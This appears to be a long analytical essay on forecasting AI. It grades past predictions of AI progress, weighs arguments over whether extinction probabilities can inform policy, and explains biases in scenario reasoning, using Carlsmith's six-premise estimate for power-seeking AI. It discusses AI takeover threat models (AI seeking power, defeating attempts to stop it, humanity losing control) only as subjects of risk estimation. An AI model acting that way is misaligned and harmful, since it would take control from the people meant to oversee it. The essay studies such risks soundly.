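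LEAP's panelists seem to have been too cautious again in 2026. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to predict the longest time horizon at 80% success that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for the Mythos preview. That exceeded the public's median forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

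METR had tested the model in March, so part of the panelists' error came from not having seen an existing result. But they also expected progress to slow sharply. If the 80% horizon kept doubling every 131 days, as the 50% horizon had since 2023, it would grow from 1.5 hours to nearly six by the end of December. Extending the trend would have given a more accurate forecast here too.

### Grading *AI 2027*

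The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, at least in its first year. The group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group calculated a pace for each prediction, with 100% meaning on schedule, and averaged across categories. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, but the group prefers the lower figure because seven of the 15 are about computing power.

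The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, far short of the 85% the scenario predicted. AI also sped up AI research less than predicted. The team now puts the speed-up at the end of 2025 near its original estimate for the start of the scenario, mainly because it has lowered its estimate for early 2025. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, but the $500 billion company valuation predicted for June came in October. Time horizons grew either on schedule or at 66% of the predicted pace. The graph published with the scenario contained an error, so the result depends on whether one uses that graph or the model it was supposed to show.

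The team judged most of its descriptions of 2025 to be on pace, including those of coding agents that sometimes save days of work and personal assistants that few people use. These judgments deserve less weight because the team was grading its own forecasts and some of the descriptions were already true at publication. The team also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now estimates the lead at zero to two months.

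A pace of 65% isn't a terrible result for a forecast. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AXRP podcast, Lifland said the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Events should come later than a well-calibrated median about half the time. When the group extended the 65% pace and allowed for slower growth in computing and staff, the scenario's takeoff moved from 2027 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Months later, METR's report on Anthropic led the group to shorten its forecasts again.

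Kokotajlo's reputation comes mostly from *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors on the later scenario AI 2027, says he got nearly everything right. Among the exceptions, American restrictions on chip exports and AI's first victory over people at the board game Diplomacy came years earlier than he expected, and a wave of AI propaganda he predicted hadn't appeared. This is impressive, but people remember the 2021 scenario because it did well. Nobody has graded all the scenarios that bloggers wrote that year, so it is hard to know how much of his success was luck.

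### Deadlines that passed

Public predictions by company leaders have a worse record. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In *2025 in AI predictions*, jessicata judges the first prediction mostly false and the second false in any sense that matters. Amodei's prediction is somewhat defensible because he didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it, and AI can easily produce huge numbers of useless lines.

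Most, but not all, of the predictions about 2025 that jessicata checked were too optimistic about AI. She counts herself as having underestimated AI in 2023, when she thought it might well solve a particular word puzzle but would probably still fail at similar ones that people find easy. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, correctly predicted that no single system would manage more than four of a list of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2025.

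A single failed prediction is weak evidence against a forecaster who gave a probability. One forecaster put a 60% chance on an OpenAI model solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, but a calibrated forecaster's 60% predictions fail 40% of the time. Vague wording is a bigger problem because it can leave it unclear whether a forecast came true. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, predicted that models could work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. On METR's software tasks, this came true if the required success rate is 50%, but not if it is 80%.

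Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is now close. In 2025, a researcher at Redwood Research put the chance of that happening at about 6%.

### Who makes forecasts, and what happens when they do

The tournament forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress, while the forecasters in jessicata's collection mostly overestimated it. Both results can be true because the two groups were chosen differently. The tournament asked everyone the same questions, whereas jessicata collected notable statements, and people are more likely to make a notable statement about next year if they expect something dramatic. AI Impacts found the same effect in older data, where public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people.

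People who think AGI is close are also more likely to become experts, because they have more reason to work on it. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* puts the resulting bias at decades, which is a good reason to expect experts' AGI dates to be too early. However, the bias hasn't made experts too optimistic about benchmarks, since those in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress on them.

AI companies have commercial reasons to sound bullish, and they also influence how forecasts resolve. Four questions in the 2025 survey depended on the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its own models, and one could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. Some forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench because they expected companies to avoid publishing alarming scores. Sarma and colleagues describe the opposite problem with FrontierMath. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to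 most of its problems and solutions. Contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day the company announced a record score.

Forecasts can also change what happens. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. The semiconductor industry used this "law" as a baseline for planning, and companies invested to avoid falling behind it. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues think AGI forecasts could work similarly, with early dates attracting money and talent that bring AGI closer. If so, a forecast could prove accurate partly because people believed it.

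A warning can make the outcome it predicts less likely. If a forecast of dangerous AI leads governments or companies to take precautions and nothing bad happens, the forecast will look like a false alarm. Simply counting correct predictions therefore favours forecasts of outcomes that people try to bring about over warnings that lead people to take precautions.

### Does accuracy on benchmarks carry over to AGI?

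A forecaster's good record on benchmarks is a good reason to trust their benchmark forecasts more, but the evidence so far suggests that such records don't help much in choosing between AGI forecasts. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to beat humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests this is because many of them agree about test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland thinks rapid benchmark progress implies that AGI is fairly close, while Ege Erdil of the company Mechanize has argued that it could still be decades away.

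The 2022 tournament also asked participants for the probability of human extinction and other disasters by 2100. Their answers had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions. Skill at short-term forecasting may still be relevant to long-term risk, since only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and the groups' accuracy varied so little that a modest relationship would have been hard to detect. But based on these results, neither people who are worried about extinction nor people who aren't can claim that the better forecasters agree with them.

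More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Because the question depends on one person's opinion, even a clear answer may not show which group understood AI better.

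## Can anyone put a probability on an unprecedented AI catastrophe?

A forecast of human extinction is even harder to check than a forecast of AGI, because nobody would be alive to check it if it came true. People still make such forecasts, and some are high. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

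The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced the most systematic estimates. Its median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and its median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to come from people's general outlook rather than anything specific to AI.

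The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose answers depended heavily on whether it asked for percentages or odds. For a follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger and had them estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes where people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

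| Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% (quartiles 0.25% and 12%) |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Same | Median 0.38% (quartiles near zero and 1%) |
| College graduates, asked for a percentage | Same | Median 2% |
| College graduates, asked for odds | Same | Median 1 in 30 million |
| Follow-up study, concerned group | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
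| Follow-up study, sceptical group | Same | 0.12% |
| Evan Hubinger | Human extinction within a decade | Over 10% |

### The case against using these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore all of these estimates. They accept that a unique event can have a probability and don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, but they question the political legitimacy of basing policy on such forecasts. They think a government that limits people's freedom must give them reasons, and that a number doesn't count as one. If it banned the open release of AI models, it would have to explain to the people who lost out why anyone should believe the forecast behind the ban.

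A forecaster could justify a probability by pointing to past cases, a tested theory or a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is available for human extinction caused by AI.

Car insurers can estimate risk well from past cases because they have data on huge numbers of similar drivers. Choosing a different dataset might change the estimate by about 20%. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

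Even a large set of relevant cases might not be enough for a reliable probability. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal takes a trend fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extends it to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a 3-in-a-billion chance over 50 years, which titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The trend holds over three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the line bent down very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times smaller.

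A tested theory can sometimes help people estimate the probability of an event nobody has observed. No asteroid impact has ended civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can estimate how frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. AI has no comparable theory. Estimates of the computation in a human brain rest on much less well-supported assumptions, and they don't show whether people could control an AI system built with that much computation.

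Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster without past cases or a theory is only guessing. In one forecasting exercise, the upper quartile of AI experts' estimates was at least 100 times the lower quartile of superforecasters', even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. Their written explanations were mostly speculation about how AI might behave. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to multiplying such guesses by enormous losses, a method they compare to Pascal's wager.

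It isn't entirely clear why the participants failed to agree. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that the disagreement would be puzzling if participants had been sifting evidence methodically, but less so if they had been looking for confirmation of what they already believed. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

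The format probably contributed too, and a better-run debate might have changed more minds. One participant commented under the institute's announcement that they usually waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten most of their reasoning. Another commenter said that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most extinction estimates are too high, partly because of the same selection effect that biases experts' AGI dates. They add that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The tournament provides some evidence of this kind of selection. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

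Another of their arguments is less convincing. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that anyone with a range of estimates in mind should report a number near the top. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the mean. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that an event's chance is one in a million, and thinks there is a 10% possibility that it is 1%. The mean is about 0.1%. This is a thousand times the value the forecaster considers most likely, but it isn't inflated, because it is the correct probability to use in a bet.

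Estimates can also be too low. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and $0.5^6$ is about 1.6%. As titotal points out, the stages were probably correlated, like Scharre's four assumptions about drone attacks. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of many steps in an AI takeover could make the same mistake.

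Narayanan and Kapoor don't examine why estimates might be too low. They say that people who want to restrict freedom have the burden of proof, and that those people rely on high estimates. Placing the burden there is a reasonable way to decide who must justify a policy, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk.

### Could a track record reveal the inflation?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past accuracy can't identify forecasters who exaggerate small risks. They imagine forecasters F and G, who predict different events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that G reports 1% when the true probability is lower. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of a better average logarithmic score than G, and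 around a trillion for the Brier score.

They give only orders of magnitude. If $\epsilon$ is G's floor of 0.01, the difference between the two average scores is proportional to $\epsilon^2$, while the random variation in each score hardly depends on $\epsilon$. The number of forecasts needed is therefore proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$, which is 100 million. Including the constants raises the number needed to about 2 billion.

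Almost all of the random variation arises because F and G get different questions, and one may get easier ones. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical whenever $p$ is at least 1%. The figures that follow are this report's own approximations and do not come from the essay.

Let $D$ be G's logarithmic penalty minus F's. When $p$ is below $\epsilon$, there are two possible outcomes:

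- If the event doesn't happen, $D = \ln\frac{1-p}{1-\epsilon} \approx \epsilon - p$, and F does slightly better.
- If the event happens, $D = -\ln(\epsilon/p)$, and G does better because G gave it a higher probability.

The second outcome has probability $p$, so the average difference for a given $p$ is about $(\epsilon - p) - p\ln(\epsilon/p)$. To average over all values of $p$ below $\epsilon$, write $p = \epsilon u$, with $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1:

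$$\text{mean of } D \approx \epsilon \int_0^1 (1 - u + u \ln u)\,du = \epsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4}\right) = \frac{\epsilon}{4}$$

The variance comes almost entirely from the few events that happen:

$$\text{variance of } D \approx \epsilon \int_0^1 u (\ln u)^2\,du = \frac{\epsilon}{4}$$

Only a fraction $\epsilon$ of all questions have a true probability below $\epsilon$, so the mean and variance across the full set are both about $\epsilon^2/4$.

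F has a 95% chance of being ahead after $N$ questions when F's expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which means that $N = 1.645^2 \times \text{variance}/\text{mean}^2$. For the full set of questions this gives

$$N \approx 2.71 \times \frac{4}{\epsilon^2} \approx 108{,}000.$$

If every question has a true probability below 1%, it gives

$$N \approx 2.71 \times \frac{4}{\epsilon} \approx 1{,}080.$$

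The last number is rough because the calculation assumes a bell curve, which fits poorly when only about five of 1,080 such events would happen. Correcting for this raises the number to about 1,400. For the Brier score, the same steps give about 81,000 questions for the full set, instead of a trillion.

Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose G gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. If G were right, about three should happen, and there would be only a 5% chance that none did. If none happens, G's numbers look too high even without F's for comparison.

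This kind of exaggeration is therefore detectable, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor claim, but an organiser would need hundreds of independent questions about rare events that resolve within a few years. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions of all kinds. More importantly, a forecaster who is good at judging the chance of a dam failure might not be good at judging the chance of human extinction from AI, and short-term accuracy in the tournament was almost unrelated to extinction estimates. The lack of a reference class is a much stronger objection than the statistical difficulty of scoring forecasts.

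### Why state a number at all?

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give a probability still have to rely on one. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Both views are hard to hold without some idea of how large the risk is and how much a policy would change it.

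Vague words also make disagreements easier to miss. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times too high for them to call it optimism. If Khan had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have known how worried she was, though Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to argue that numbers confuse people.

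Putting numbers on beliefs can also expose contradictions. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI cyberattack that shuts down a country's power grid at 1%. After such an attack, they say, they would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These figures imply that the probability of an attack followed by extinction is $0.01 \times 0.001$, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's estimate for extinction by any route. At least one of the three numbers has to change. The contradiction would have been harder to notice if the sceptic had only said "extremely unlikely", "unlikely" and "much more worried".

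Published probabilities also let readers see when opinion changes. In mid-December 2021, the Metaculus community gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine before 2023. The estimate rose to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, while news articles still carried confident predictions in both directions. Russia invaded on 24 February. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in geopolitics, but this example doesn't show that it works for extinction, because the forecasters could follow troop movements and knew of earlier invasions.

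The best reply is that governments often can't avoid using bad probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned NASA against launching it. Like AI forecasters, the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. When doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to work with contested expert estimates. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), a response to the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and his colleagues, similarly questions whether anyone can justify strong precautions against rare disasters without tacitly judging how likely those disasters are. Taleb's group favours such precautions but calls superforecasting a "masquerade".

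Unreliable estimates don't justify confidence that AI is safe either. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asks how they can be sure that restrictions are unnecessary if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader agrees that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but adds that the policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives governments a good reason not to ban something because of a 3% estimate, but it doesn't justify acting as if the estimate were zero.

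Another comment raises a problem for both sides, which is that the probability of a catastrophe depends on what people do to prevent it. Astronomers can estimate how often a large asteroid would hit Earth if nobody tried to deflect it, but there is no such baseline for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Suppose a forecaster thinks that governments have an 80% chance of acting, and that the risk would be 0.5% if they acted and 8% if they didn't. The overall forecast is $0.8 \times 0.5\% + 0.2 \times 8\% = 2\%$. A minister who read only the 2% might decide that action was unnecessary, even though inaction would raise the risk to 8%. For most decisions, a pair of forecasts that assume different policies would be much more useful than a single number.

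### Percentages and odds

The institute's survey of college graduates suggests that some extinction estimates depend more on how the question is asked than on what the respondent believes. When asked for percentages, the median graduate gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance from AI.

The institute then asked respondents from the same sample to give their estimates as "1 in X". It first showed them ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction from AI, it fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

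titotal attributes the change to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers are already in mind. People mostly see odds in connection with very unlikely events, such as winning a lottery, and they mostly see percentages between 1 and 100. Either format could therefore pull an estimate towards itself. The experiment can't show how much of the change came from the format, because the examples changed at the same time. It would take a further survey, with the same examples written as percentages, to separate the two.

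Neither set of answers is a good estimate of the risk. A 2% answer may only mean "possible but unlikely", while 1 in 30 million would make AI extinction less likely than a random baby becoming president, and few of the respondents could have justified that much confidence. According to the institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, people usually ignore very unlikely events, but greatly overestimate their probability when asked about them.

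It is less clear how far this undermines the experts' estimates. An institute employee, speaking personally, thought that experts were probably less affected because most had already thought the question through, and that superforecasters were more used to probabilities. This is plausible, but even if the format affected experts a thousand times less than the public, it could still change their estimates by a factor of 600. Anyone who cites the 3% median has reason to wonder what the same experts would have said if asked for odds.

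### Reporting confidence separately

A forecaster who distrusts a single number can give a range instead. This range, called an imprecise probability, includes every value the forecaster considers compatible with the evidence.

Betting shows the difference between a precise probability and a range. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if an AI system causes a disaster that kills at least a million people by 2050. A forecaster with a precise probability of 1% would buy the ticket for less than £1 and sell it for more. A forecaster whose range is 0.1% to 10% would buy it only below 10p and sell it only above £10. Between those prices, the range doesn't determine whether they should buy, sell or do neither.

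A range of probabilities is often a more honest description of what someone knows than a single estimate, but choosing the range still takes judgement. Its ends are as hard to justify as a single estimate, and widening it to 0 to 100% to avoid being wrong would make it useless.

Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, keep the probability but recommend reporting separately how good its basis is. They divide confidence into three parts:

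- **Reliability of the evidence.** An analyst who gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning may have studied the race closely and found it even, or may know nothing about it. The second estimate depends much more on the analyst's prior assumptions.
- **Range of reasonable opinion.** Climate scientists can all use detailed simulations and still reach substantially different conclusions, because they choose different data and models.
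- **Responsiveness to new information.** Further study might change one estimate a lot and another hardly at all.

The third part matters even when two forecasts give the same overall probability. Suppose one forecaster is sure that the risk of some disaster is 1%. Another thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 10%, which averages to about 1%. Both should accept the same bets today, but the second forecaster has much more to gain from research, which might show that the risk is almost zero or ten times the current estimate.

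In classical decision theory, the reliability of the evidence doesn't affect the best choice once the probability is fixed, but it often matters in politics. In 2007 US intelligence analysts were almost certain that a site called al-Kibar was part of a Syrian nuclear weapons programme. They couldn't find the other facilities that such a programme would need, so Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told President George W. Bush that he had only low confidence in the analysts' judgement. Bush decided not to strike, because his policy of preemption required an imminent threat. Israel bombed the site later that year, and the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2011 that it had very likely been a nuclear reactor.

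Extinction forecasts do badly on the first two parts, as Narayanan and Kapoor note. How readily forecasters would revise them is harder to assess. Months of argument changed few minds in the tournament, but new evidence might change more. Hubinger, for example, says that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, and a plan that had survived serious testing would presumably lower his estimate.

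Reporting confidence separately also seems practical. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiments, national security professionals took all three parts into account when they evaluated high-stakes decisions, and even inexperienced people recruited online could tell them apart. A government would learn much more from a statement such as "about 3%, on weak evidence, with reasonable estimates from 0.1% to 20%" than from "3%" alone.

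### When the argument itself might be wrong

A calculated risk can be far less certain than it looks. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation only gives the probability of a disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The theory might be wrong, the model might leave something out, or someone might have made a mistake in the arithmetic. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

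$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Their test case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared would create a black hole that could destroy Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists never published a probability for this, but that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of less than $10^{-40}$.

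Suppose that the argument behind this number has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, and that the chance of disaster would then be one in a million. These inputs are only illustrative. The formula gives

$$P(X) \approx 10^{-40} + 10^{-6} \times 10^{-4} \approx 10^{-10}.$$

The result is still tiny, but it is $10^{30}$ times the original estimate. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so replacing $10^{-40}$ with $10^{-50}$ would make no practical difference.

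A second argument would help much more. For billions of years, cosmic rays have caused collisions more energetic than the collider's, and Earth has survived. If this argument also had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both arguments failed would be one in 100 million, and the estimated risk would fall to $10^{-14}$.

Even a careful argument may be more likely to be wrong than it seems. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), by Jeffrey Friedman, studied about 2,000 national security officials. According to ScienceBlog, when officials gave a statement a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less confident in every answer. Physicists who spend months checking a safety calculation are surely more reliable than officials answering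 a survey, but their feeling of certainty is not proof either.

The same formula can also lower a high estimate. Suppose someone has an argument that superintelligent AI would almost inevitably seek power and defeat any attempt to stop it, which implies a 90% chance of extinction. They think the argument has a 30% chance of being sound, and that the risk would be 2% if it isn't. Their overall estimate should be

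$$0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.02 \times 0.7 \approx 0.28.$$

This is still a very high risk, but less than a third of what the argument implies. People who report 90% because they can't find a flaw in the argument aren't accounting for the chance that it has one they missed.

$P(X \mid \text{not } A)$ is usually the hardest part to estimate. A flaw in an argument that AI is safe, or in an argument that it is dangerous, doesn't make the opposite conclusion likely. In titotal's example of one way to get this wrong, a man who knows little about volcanoes is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. He says 5%, because he thinks that being 99% sure it won't happen would be overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high. Someone who applied the same reasoning to the collider, and gave disaster a 50% chance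 if the safety argument failed, would conclude that the collider had a 1-in-20,000 chance of destroying Earth.

Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a model can't be used to calculate the chance that it is wrong, or the risk if it is. The formula therefore can't turn a guess about AI into a measurement, but it does show how much confidence an extreme estimate requires. A sceptic who thinks the risk would be 1% if their reasoning is wrong must be at least 99.99% sure of that reasoning to put the chance of extinction below one in a million. A pessimist who thinks the risk would be 2% if their reasoning is wrong must be about 90% sure of that reasoning to put the chance above 90%. No argument about how superintelligent AI would behave has been tested in a way that would justify either level of confidence. Estimates from a small fraction of 1% to several tens of percent are much easier to defend,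 and people can reasonably disagree about where in that range the risk lies.

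## How can a scenario be taken seriously without being mistaken for a prediction?

A scenario is a detailed description of one possible course of events, not necessarily the most likely one. Because nobody can calculate the risk of an AI catastrophe from past cases, people often argue about it by describing how one might happen. A good scenario can show that a disaster is possible or draw attention to a danger that nobody had considered. It can also lead people to overestimate or underestimate the risk, depending on how they use it.

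### Why detail persuades

Every detail in a story is one more thing that has to come true. For any two events $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \le P(B).$$

If a story has ten details and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11% chance of being right. But details supply causes and motives, which make a story easier to believe.

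The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The forecasters therefore rated the combination more than three times as likely as the suspension alone. It can't be more likely, because every case of invasion and suspension is also a case of suspension.

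Each forecaster saw only one version, so none gave contradictory answers. The mention of Poland may also have reminded the second group of a route to a break that the first group had overlooked. If so, part of the problem was that the first group's estimate was too low.

An overlooked route can't explain all of Tversky and Kahneman's results, though. They asked 115 students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The students could see both options, and 58% wrongly chose the second. In another version, the man over 55 was a different man, and only 29% made the mistake. The link between age and heart attacks therefore seems to cause much of the error. People may first judge how likely a heart attack is for a man over 55, which is easier, and then not adjust their answer enough. A reader of a story about an AI takeover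 could similarly notice how naturally each event follows from the last and forget to ask how likely the first one was.

Splitting an event into parts can also raise its estimated probability. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with support theory, which holds that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description brings a certain amount of evidence to mind, called its support, $s$. The judged probability of $A$ as opposed to $B$ is

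$$\frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}.$$

Suppose a reader gives "an AI disaster" a support of 3 and "no AI disaster" a support of 7, which implies a 30% chance of disaster. The reader then considers cyberattacks, engineered pandemics, loss of control and all other AI disasters separately. If each has a support of 1.5, the total is 6, and the implied probability of a disaster rises to $6/13$, or 46%, even though the reader has learned nothing new about AI. The higher number could still be better if the reader had forgotten about pandemics, but the reader should also split "no AI disaster" into parts before comparing the two.

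Philip Tetlock found that experts have the same problem. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises in which specialists worked through several possible futures for a country. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Experts who drew on many ideas showed a larger excess than those who relied on one big theory, probably because they could more easily imagine how each future might come about. They also generally had better forecasting records, so being a good forecaster doesn't prevent this mistake. A simple remedy is to list all the outcomes, including unexciting ones, and make the probabilities add up to 100%.

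### When multiplying makes a risk look too small

The opposite error can occur when someone breaks a catastrophe into steps and multiplies their probabilities. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy. He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column shows the result if the first five probabilities are each ten percentage points higher.

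| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans | 65% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build systems that pursue the intended goals than ones that don't but still look attractive to use | 40% | 50% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 75% |
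| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 50% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **12%** |

Few people could say with confidence that the third premise has a probability of 40% rather than 50%. But small changes like this, made to five premises at once, more than double the final probability.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the characteristic mistake in such calculations the "multiple-stage fallacy". One part of it is treating steps as more independent than they are, as Nate Silver probably did with Trump's nomination. Carlsmith's formula avoids this because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises. But thinking conditionally is hard, because people have to imagine that several things they consider unlikely have already happened, and then work out what else would probably be true.

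To see how much this can matter, suppose there is a 50% chance that AI systems are hard to control. In that case the third, fourth and fifth premises have probabilities of 70%, 90% and 70%. If the systems are easy to control, the probabilities are 10%, 40% and 10%. The averages are 40%, 65% and 40%, exactly Carlsmith's numbers. But if the third premise is true, the systems are probably hard to control, so the conditional probability of the fourth rises to 84%. If both are true, the fifth rises to 66%. The probability of all six premises is then

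$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.84 \times 0.66 \times 0.95 \approx 11\%.$$

Someone who used the averages by mistake would get 5%.

The other part of the fallacy is leaving out other ways the same outcome could happen. Carlsmith's six premises give a 5% chance of one kind of AI catastrophe before 2070. If other kinds had an independent 3% chance, the total would be about 8%. It is therefore a mistake to quote the 5% as the whole risk from AI, although Carlsmith's calculation isn't wrong to cover only one kind.

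Carlsmith later raised his estimate to about 10%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a contest run by the grantmaker Future Fund, notes that he doesn't seem to have published which of the six numbers changed. The essay also gives some evidence of how much multiplying lowers people's estimates. Its author, a health economist, surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. They gave probabilities for steps similar to Carlsmith's, assuming that someone builds AGI, and estimated the overall risk directly. Their direct estimates averaged 23.2%, while multiplying the average answers for each step gave 18.7%. For the 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginal experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%.

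Multiplying therefore lowered the estimates by a fifth to a quarter. In theory, the fallacy could have a much larger effect. The effect was smaller here perhaps partly because respondents answered both kinds of question in one survey and tried to make their answers consistent. The estimates depend more here on who answers the questions than on which of the two methods is used.

### The dispute over averages

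*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* is better known for its more radical claim that most estimates of AI risk are too high because they leave out how uncertain each step is. The Future Fund had put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if AGI is built, and had said that an estimate of 3%, for example, would greatly change its priorities. The essay's best estimate for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is 1.6%.

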